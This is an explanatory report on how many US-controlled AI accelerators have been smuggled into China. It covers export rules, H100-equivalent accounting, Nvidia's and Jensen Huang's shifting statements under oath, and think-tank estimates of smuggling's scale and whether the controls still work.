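# How many smuggled AI chips have reached China, and how much they matter

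## What counts as a smuggled chip and how compute is measured

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time officials have started from a presumption that they would refuse one. Some chips have reached China anyway, by way of shell companies and brokers. Nobody has an official count. Researchers have a set of criminal cases, a fair amount of investigative journalism, and several statistical attempts to get from these to a total. One of the attempts, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), arrives at about 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled by the end of 2025, and its researchers are 90% confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the rated computing speed of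 one H100, a chip from the US company Nvidia.)

Figures like this are easy to misread because the same model of chip can be legal to ship one month and illegal the next, and a shipment with a high dollar value may contain relatively little computing power.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs a huge number of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. These operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training builds a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Inference runs the finished model for users.

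Both training and inference require many chips. To train a leading model, a developer networks a very large number of accelerators and runs them all on the same calculation for a long time. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the computing power used per frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a company that cannot add chips falls behind quickly. Inference needs more chips as the number of users grows and answers get longer.

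What an accelerator is good for depends largely on its arithmetic speed, which the US rules express as "total processing performance" (TPP), and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off the chip. Training needs plenty of both, while inference is often limited more by bandwidth.

Chinese developers can use Huawei's domestic Ascend chips, but many prefer Nvidia's. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. He wants the controls kept, and much of his case rests on manufacturers' published specifications, so the DeepSeek finding is stronger evidence because it comes from a likely customer. US rules also bar Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at foreign plants such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and McGuire argues that China's own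 plants cannot make enough 910Cs to meet demand.

### Which chips were illegal, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued the first chip rule in October 2022. It covered chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, so it also covered the H100, which Nvidia was just starting to ship. The rule was based on arithmetic performance and how fast chips exchange data with one another, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count all the AI computing power available to China. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100. The new chips were legal to sell in China, and customers there bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

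BIS closed that gap a year later with a rule issued in October 2023 and effective from 17 November. Its new performance limits ruled out the A800 and H800. The rule also created a worldwide licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by taking delivery in another country. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but unusually fast memory. Shipments of the H20 began in February 2024.

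In this report, a smuggled chip is one that entered China in breach of US export rules. Whether an H20 counts depends partly on when it entered. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, so one that entered China without a licence in May 2025 was smuggled. In July 2025 the US government lifted the restriction, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. An H20 that entered that autumn with US permission was not smuggled, even if it evaded the Chinese restrictions.

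On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within those limits, but the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, is not. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, applicants must also certify that US supply is sufficient, submit the chips to third-party testing in the United States and check their customers.

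Legal H200s then arrived slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China began to admit some under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, names ByteDance and Tencent as the first recipients, each with a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, in its third quarter. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

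The table puts these dates beside ChinaTalk's estimates of legal purchases, which draw on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Nvidia chip | Legal sale to China | Estimated legal purchases | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 0.32 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 0.32 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 1 |
| H100 | Controlled since October 2022 | No estimate | 1 |
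| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025; US restriction lifted July 2025, Chinese restrictions followed | 1,495,000 (to April 2025) | 0.15 |
| H200 | By licence from January 2026; Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026 | No estimate | About 1 |
| B200 | Never | None | About 2.5 |

### Smuggling, legal imports and rented compute

A smuggled chip is a controlled chip physically moved into mainland China in breach of the US rules in force at the time. Smugglers get it there by diversion, which means redirecting chips from a declared buyer or country towards China. The chips are usually then resold inside China. Epoch AI points out that Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that the United States controls, so sellers can advertise, which is one reason journalists have been able to find them.

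An Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre was not necessarily smuggled. A company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 did so legally and is allowed to keep using them. To show that a chip is contraband, an investigator needs to know its model and roughly when it crossed the border. US export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a legal sale "to China" may involve chips that never reach the mainland.

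Remote access means that Chinese customers use chips that stay in data centres abroad. It is not smuggling, and until very recently it was generally legal. BIS advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud fell outside the export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Customers still could not be on sanctions lists or use the capacity for prohibited end uses.

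That position changed on 19 November 2026. The new rule, explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before supplying controlled chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers diversion a particular risk there. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable. The rule does not make a rented chip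 in Malaysia a smuggled one, and the published estimates, which stop at the end of 2025, distinguish between rented and smuggled chips.

Chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought for use outside China are harder to classify. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that this left the subsidiaries in an ambiguous position for about a year. It cites one industry source who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have gone to Chinese-linked entities abroad in that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) disagreed in its guidance of 31 May, saying that the headquarters requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the non-enforcement policy had never covered those sales.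 If the bureau is right, some of the sales broke US rules, but the chips do not belong in a count of smuggled ones because they never entered mainland China.

Huawei's own chips don't count as smuggled either, even those with an illicit origin. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for Huawei through front companies, in breach of US rules. ChinaTalk counts Ascend chips as domestic compute regardless of where the silicon came from.

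### The H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different models needs a common unit. To get a chip's H100e, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (Eight bits is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Smaller numbers are less precise and faster to process.) An H20 comes out at about 0.15, so

1,495,352 H20s × 0.1496 ≈ 223,700 H100e.

On this measure, a B200 counts as about 2.5, so about 89,000 B200s equal the entire legal supply of nearly 1.5 million H20s.

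H100e badly understates the H20's value for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the hardware has to read the model's parameters out of memory, so the arithmetic units can spend much of their time waiting. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy the 2023 rule but gave the chip unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it "arguably more powerful than the H100" for serving inference. If the two chips are merely equal at inference, China's H20s are equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s for that work, nearly seven times what the H100e figure suggests. Most of the Nvidia chips that China bought legally are H20s, whereas smugglers have had strong reasons to choose the H100 and the B200. Counting in H100e therefore overstates how much smuggled chips matter for running models, relative to legal ones.

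H100e also counts an H800 as a full H100, although Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips, which is a handicap when thousands of them train one model together. Blackwell chips can speed up inference by using 4-bit numbers, but a measure based on 8-bit performance doesn't include this. H100e probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk uses their rated speed to convert 650,000 Ascend 910Cs into about 499,000 H100e, but at DeepSeek's figure of 60% of an H100, they would be worth 390,000. H100e is a reasonable first approximation for training but a poor one for inference, and it doesn't reflect whether the owner can keep the chips running.

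### Chips, dollars and H100e

Court documents and news reports often give the value of a shipment and leave out the number of chips. Getting from one to the other means guessing the models and the price. Epoch AI's price ranges for 2025 centre on about $11,400 for an H20, $25,600 for an H100 or H200, and $37,500 for a B200 of the kind that Nvidia sells in its large server racks. Here is what a billion dollars buys at those prices:

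| All spent on | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 88,000 | 13,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| B200 | 27,000 | 67,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of chips falls by more than two-thirds while the computing power rises fivefold. An analyst who has the right dollar value but the wrong mix of models can therefore misestimate the computing power by a large factor.

Prices also complicate the estimates. Epoch AI estimates that chips on the Chinese grey market can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Its list of alleged cases includes a deal for about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million at the grey-market price. Many reported values also cover whole servers, not just the chips. In one breakdown, a server with eight H100s cost 38% more than the eight chips alone.

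Chip counts can also mislead because chips differ in computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all of these were H100s and H200s and counted them as 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI interpreted the same estimate as including about one-third A100s, which are less powerful, and converted it to 103,000 H100e.

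Estimates also differ in whether they count the chips that arrive in a year (the flow) or all the chips that have arrived so far (the stock). Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e is a stock, and its central estimate of the flow in 2025 is 480,000. Whether enforcement is working is mostly a question about the flow, while what Chinese companies can train or run depends on the stock, because chips already in China would keep working for a while even if all smuggling ended. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years, which puts some of the A100s from before the controls at or past the end of their lives. ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips from its total, so the number still running must be somewhat lower than the number it says China has acquired.

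## The position that diversion is small or unproven

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the best-known holder of this position. In May 2025 he told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, under oath before two House committees, he would not repeat it. Nvidia has narrowed its position and now says that chips leak out of the supply chain, that no company can stop this alone, and that it never knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them.

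These claims are easy to confuse. A million chips could have been smuggled into China even if Nvidia did nothing wrong, and smuggling could already have been large in May 2025 even if nobody had good evidence of it then. Whether diversion is small is a separate question, and Nvidia has never given a number for it.

### Nvidia's case in 2025

In May 2025, Huang based his argument mainly on the size and weight of the hardware. He said that a Grace Blackwell rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would carry one off in a backpack, and that systems that size are fairly easy to keep track of. He added that Nvidia's customers knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying, so they policed themselves.

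This argument has some merit. A rack of that kind needs liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity, so it can only go in a building prepared for it, which an inspector can visit. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same point in June 2025, saying that the racks are eight feet tall and hard to remove, so the government can send someone to a data centre to count them. Nvidia has also argued that data centres built from smuggled chips work badly because it will not service them. If all of this is right, large-scale smuggling is hard to do, easy to spot and not worth much to the buyer.

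The weakness is that the argument is about racks. Nvidia's partners also sell H100s and H200s in servers of eight chips, which weigh roughly 130 kilograms each. Suppose that Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e is correct and that every smuggled chip was an H100 in one of these servers:

660,000 ÷ 8 = 82,500 servers

82,500 × 130 kg ≈ 10,700 tonnes

A forty-foot shipping container carries about 26 tonnes, so by weight the whole trade would fit into about 410 containers. Servers are bulky, so the real number might be a thousand or more over about three years. The port of Singapore handles that many in under an hour. The whole trade is too heavy to move in backpacks but not too heavy for ordinary freight, so the question is whether anyone tracks the freight to its destination.

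Counting racks has a different problem, because servers can be moved after the count. In December 2025 a news report alleged that smugglers had set up data centres outside China, let inspectors see them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom" data centres and that the idea seemed far-fetched, though it would pursue any tip. The allegation may be wrong, but an inspection would miss a scheme like this, so a clean inspection is good evidence only of where the servers were that day.

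Nvidia was scornful of outside claims more generally. When Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, argued for tighter controls in spring 2025, it cited smugglers who had hidden chips under a fake pregnant belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these tall tales. Both anecdotes came from real customs seizures, but Nvidia's scorn was partly justified, because we can infer almost nothing about the supply of data-centre hardware from a few parcels of components.

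A more serious objection to the outside estimates is that they depend on a guess about what fraction of smuggled compute prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. A guess that is too low inflates the total. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is more than five times the bottom, and a sceptic can reasonably say that such an uncertain figure should not carry much weight in policy.

That is a reason to think the scale of diversion is uncertain, but not that it is small. Even the low end of the interval, 290,000 H100e, exceeds the computing power of all the H20s that China had bought legally by April 2025. A sceptic who claims diversion is small would have to show that the detection rate is far higher than Epoch AI assumes, and Nvidia has not published such an argument.

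### What US officials said about scale

The US government did not back Huang's claim, and its officials disagreed about the risk of diversion. At his confirmation hearing for commerce secretary in January 2025, Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and found ways around the controls. In May, in the same week as Huang's "no evidence" remark, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance to help companies recognise attempted diversion. In June, Sacks played down the risk, and within days Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House hearing that chip smuggling was happening.

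Some of this disagreement arises because the officials were discussing different things. Sacks was defending sales to large, closely watched data centres in friendly countries, where counting racks is a sensible check. Kessler was addressing the whole export system, including small resellers and shell companies. Lutnick's remark is the hardest to use as evidence, because some of DeepSeek's chips could have been legally bought A800s and H800s, and he did not separate these from chips obtained in breach of the rules.

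By the end of 2025 the US government was treating smuggling as a fact. On 8 December, the day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department", according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*. The reply from Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, also took smuggling for granted. He defended the licensed sales by saying there was an obvious difference between smuggling chips to unknown buyers and exporting inspected chips to named ones.

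The $160 million is an official figure for one case. At Epoch AI's central price of $25,600 for an H100 or H200, it would buy about 6,250 chips, or slightly under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the total. Neither the Justice Department nor the Commerce Department has published an estimate of smuggling beyond the cases. The bureau's November 2026 rule rests partly on the risk of diversion, without a public figure for how much has occurred.

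Congress has been no more precise. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, opened its hearing on 3 December 2026 by citing "troubling reports" of diversion (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He then mentioned Chinese developers who use chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which is not smuggling. A senator who wants to close both routes has little reason to separate them, but his remarks do not indicate how many chips smugglers have moved.

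### What Huang conceded under oath

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China interviewed Huang on 1 December 2026 about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over possible smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing. Huang had resigned in November and returned to his post that month at Trump's urging.

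*Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang's prepared statement: "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Huang also said he believed Nvidia had followed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Doesn't Believe Chips Were Diverted* (2026) quotes the assurance about customers, but its headline goes well beyond it. The assurance covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers when it sold to them, so it could be true however many chips were smuggled afterwards.

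The next day's headlines reported the opposite. *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China* (Dent, 2026) covered the same appearance. By then, Huang had spent nearly twelve hours answering questions, and the lawmakers who heard him had given the press their accounts.

The Republican and Democratic accounts differ on how far Huang backed away from his 2025 statement. The Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), says Huang told members that he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny them. When members asked him several times whether he stood by his 2025 statement, he pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the committee's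 senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted that he "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China".

Declining to deny a report is weaker than agreeing with it, so it matters which Huang did. The committees released the 253-page transcript on 4 December. The majority's guide to it, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), says that on pages 14 to 16 Huang first refuses to repeat his denials and then admits that there is evidence of smuggling. Faisal's *Jensen Huang Said 'I Don't Recall' 138 Times* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't dispute that there is smuggling." NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports his explanation that other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which go on to data centres and cloud services, with "too many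 points of leakages" along the way. Meeks's version looks more accurate, at least on whether smuggling happens, because Huang's explanation accepts that chips leak.

Huang went a little further at the Senate hearing two days later. "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote in his opening statement (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also changed his wording on Megaspeed. On Tuesday he said that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips. On Thursday he said that he "did not believe" it had been diverting them, that he had seen recent media reports that raised more questions, and that he wanted to get to the bottom of it. The second version describes only what he had believed and leaves open what Megaspeed did.

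Under questioning, Huang said that "there are sources of leakages" on the path to the data centre. AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China* says in one place that he conceded smuggling was likely, and in another that he acknowledged smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. The second description fits better with what he had told the House. He still insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly diverted anything.

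He did not concede any number of smuggled chips. His Senate statement gives no figure, and neither do the committees' summaries or NPR's report on the transcript. He may not have been able to give one. By the Republicans' account, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in or why the sales stopped, and he named Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, as the person responsible for export compliance. The majority counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

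According to the Republican summary, Huang had seen reports that smuggling had occurred. His testimony removes a prominent denial, but if those reports were the same journalism and court cases everyone else relies on, it adds no independent evidence about scale and is no reason to raise estimates of the number of smuggled chips.

### How much the missing evidence was worth

"No evidence" can be a strong argument or an empty one, depending on how hard people have looked. Take someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that a given data centre has diverted its chips or that it hasn't. An inspection that would catch diversion 90% of the time finds nothing. The probability of diversion should fall from 50% to about 9%:

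(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If the inspection would catch diversion only 5% of the time, the same clean result barely lowers the probability, to just under 49%.

The question, then, is how good Nvidia's checks were, and there is little public evidence on this. According to NPR, Huang told the House committees that site visits to Megaspeed had found nothing to support the claims of smuggling. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, but that he learned of this only afterwards and did not know the reason. The listing suggests that someone at Nvidia did not think the site visits had settled the matter, though it does not prove diversion, since a company can stop selling to a customer out of caution.

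Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" was also too strong when he first made it. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, though it was unclear where the servers had ended up. Journalists had been reporting on the Chinese resale market since before then. Huang could have accurately said that the evidence was patchy or that nobody had established the scale of diversion.

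Nvidia had reasons to prefer the stronger claim. It earns its revenue from the first sale, wherever the chips go afterwards, and evidence of widespread diversion strengthens the case for new licensing rules that would lose it customers. It also had a legal reason, because under the US export regulations "knowledge" of a violation includes awareness of a high probability that it will occur, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. Huang's assurances about what Nvidia *believed* are therefore legally relevant. After the interview, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, used the phrase "willful blindness", which is a more serious charge in light of this definition. However, Mast applied it to Huang's understanding of national security in general, and no court has found that Nvidia broke the export rules.

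At the Senate hearing, Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly in public "as part of a deliberate strategy" to profit from diversion, AP reports. Huang denies knowing of any diversion by Nvidia's customers. His change of position doesn't settle whether he lied, because people also change their minds when the evidence improves. A record of the warnings that reached him or his compliance staff before May 2025 would settle the question.

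Those who argue that smuggling is large also have interests at stake. Anthropic's models compete with those of Chinese developers, who would have less compute under tighter controls. Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, used the release of the transcript to call for export-control legislation before the end of the year. Meeks used his statement to attack the administration over its dealings with Nvidia. None of them gains from a finding that smuggling is modest. Huang, newly reinstated and facing angry lawmakers from both parties, also had a strong incentive in December 2026 to sound more contrite than he had the year before.

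With so many interested parties, it makes sense to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check, such as shipping records, serial numbers and indictments. Nvidia may hold some of the most useful data. Huang told the Senate that the company has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but his statement includes no results from it. If Nvidia published the number of controlled chips it has sold in Southeast Asia and the share whose current location it can confirm, outsiders could for the first time test the claim that diversion is small.

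Whether diversion is small depends on what it is compared with. Nvidia sells so many chips worldwide that diversion could be a small fraction of its sales and still add a lot to the computing power available in China.

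## The position that smuggling is large but the controls still work

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, both US think tanks, have written about chip smuggling since 2023. They think smuggling is large in scale, but they want the United States to keep its controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a similar view. All three think controls can let many chips through and still keep out many more.

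### Success by degree

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, told The Cipher Brief that no export control is leakproof and that the aim should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". On this view, the important measure is how much computing power China has compared with its rivals and with what it would have if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

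Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose US developers have 100 units of compute. China would have 40 without controls and 10 if everyone obeyed them. Smugglers then bring in another 10. They have doubled China's compute, but the controls still keep out 20 of the 30 units that they were meant to keep out. In general,

share still blocked = 1 − S/W

where S is the smuggled compute and W is the compute that the controls would withhold if nobody broke them. Here it is 1 − 10/30, or two-thirds.

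The smuggled share of China's compute is a poor measure of how well the controls work. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, it cut China's legal supply, so the smuggled share would have risen even if smuggling had not increased.

McGuire cares most about how China compares with the United States. He argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity generation, which leaves computing power as the main US advantage. A legally exported chip erodes that advantage as much as a smuggled one, so he opposed the H200 licences. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. A House committee said in November 2026 that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline on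 the Council on Foreign Relations website. Licences on that scale could matter more to his argument than smuggling does, though the approved chips may not all have been delivered.

James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expects less from the controls. He told The Cipher Brief that the most capable models need more and more compute, while the compute needed to match any given level of capability falls each year. If China were short of chips, it would therefore still produce good models, but later than the leaders.

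Rasser likewise says that controls buy time. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, points out that Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it. The forum means this as a caution, but Rasser sees delay as the purpose of controls. After Huang's Senate testimony, McGuire called for closing the gaps in the controls and buying time to upgrade encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

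### Four reasons to expect large-scale smuggling

In the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers had probably moved more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024. They based the estimate on a numerical model, but also made a qualitative case in four parts.

They first point out that Chinese companies and brokers have often got around US technology controls, and that few have been penalized. In 2022, firms in China shipped over $570 million worth of US chips to Russia despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. This shows that brokers in China will break US rules when it is profitable, but the shipments were mostly ordinary chips leaving China, so they are little evidence of how many AI servers enter the country.

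They next argue that Chinese developers had an incentive to obtain smuggled chips. The best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best legal export, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Of 22 notable models that were developed only in China and whose training hardware is known, just two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that Chinese developers want foreign chips, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because they could have trained the other models on A100s, A800s and H800s bought legally.

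Press reports give more direct evidence. In 2023 journalists found sellers handling tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that could have entered China before the ban. By 2024 they found deals for hundreds or thousands of H100s, which had never been legal to sell there. In one deal, a broker helped a Chinese company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented data-centre space to hold 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later. Sellers told reporters they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

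Finally, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, Baidu Tieba, gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

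which is close to the stock of about 100,000 H100s that they infer. I would put little weight on this number. Sellers who advertise their stock may have more of it than others, two sellers may list the same servers, and some listings are probably fake. Grunewald and Fist themselves treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

History and incentives are reasons to expect smuggling, but they don't show how much there is. The press reports and listings are evidence of its scale, though they partly overlap because reporters found many of their sources among sellers who advertise online.

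### Undermined, but still effective

Grunewald and Fist say that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" US attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI, but that the controls "still significantly constrain Chinese companies". Both can be true. In the invented example, smuggling doubles China's compute, and the controls still block two-thirds of what they were meant to block. But the claim that the controls still constrain Chinese companies needs its own evidence, and most of their paper is about smuggling.

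Grunewald and Fist also dispute the claim that the success of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models proved the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023 and only 10 to 30% less powerful than the chips available elsewhere. Grunewald and Fist argue that the effective restrictions had not been in force long enough to make a large difference. That argument was reasonable in June 2025 but is harder to make now, three years after the October 2023 rule.

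Statements by Chinese AI developers are better evidence. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years was at most 20%, because of the shortage of compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said that the gap with the United States might be widening. FDD (2026), House testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tight controls, quotes both. On Epoch AI's central estimate, about 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute had reached China by the time of the conference, but this had not ended the shortage.

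There are two reasons for caution. First, executives may find it convenient to blame hardware when their models fall behind. Second, much of the hardware shortage might come from separate US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, which could stay in place if the United States dropped its controls on finished chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the same event that the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the equipment that China needs to make its own chips.

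The evidence that smuggling is costly, slow and risky is weak, and some of the contrary evidence comes from supporters of the controls. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. They cite a Financial Times article headlined "Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US". But the buyer of the 2,400 H100s paid $50,000 per chip, including servers, and Epoch AI estimates a large grey-market mark-up.

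A small mark-up on smuggled chips would be some evidence against this position. If Chinese buyers were desperate for chips and smugglers could bring in only a few, the buyers should bid up the price. One possible explanation is that the largest Chinese companies stay out of the grey market because they fear US sanctions, so their demand doesn't affect its prices. In that case the controls could be leaving the largest companies short of chips while smaller ones buy what they need.

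### Why they want more enforcement

Grunewald and Fist argue that smuggling is widespread because Chinese buyers and brokers are willing to break US law, US chips are better than Chinese ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to enforce the rules. The bureau had about $55 million in 2024 for export enforcement across all controlled products, and six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. If they are right, weak enforcement explains some of the smuggling, and a better-funded bureau could reduce it.

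They would require companies to notify the bureau when controlled chips change owner or location abroad, and would pay whistleblowers. They also want chips whose location can be verified. A trusted server sends the chip a query and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds must be within about 600 kilometres of it, and so cannot be in China. Sanders believes this technology could cut smuggling to negligible levels.

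*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by Harithas, also calls for better enforcement. It concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, and proposes that the government certify distributors and require approved shippers.

### How much leakage would be too much

Grunewald and Fist do not name a leakage rate at which the controls would stop being worth having. Rasser wants evasion "limited in scale" but gives no limit. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, comes closer to setting a threshold by saying that the controls' success depends on preventing large-scale chip smuggling. By Epoch AI's estimate, that condition has already failed, unless "large-scale" means well above 660,000 H100e.

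In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire said that the United States is in good shape if it out-produces China in computing power by 50 times, 20 times "or even 10x". He was comparing Nvidia's production with Huawei's, not measuring leakage, so smuggled chips count on the American side because Nvidia made them.

It is easy to put them back in roughly. On McGuire's most generous assumption, Huawei made 800,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025, or about 610,000 H100e at their rated speed. He puts this at about 5% of Nvidia's output, which implies about 12.2 million H100e for Nvidia and a lead of 20 times. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought in another 480,000 H100e that year:

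12.2 million ÷ (0.61 million + 0.48 million) ≈ 11

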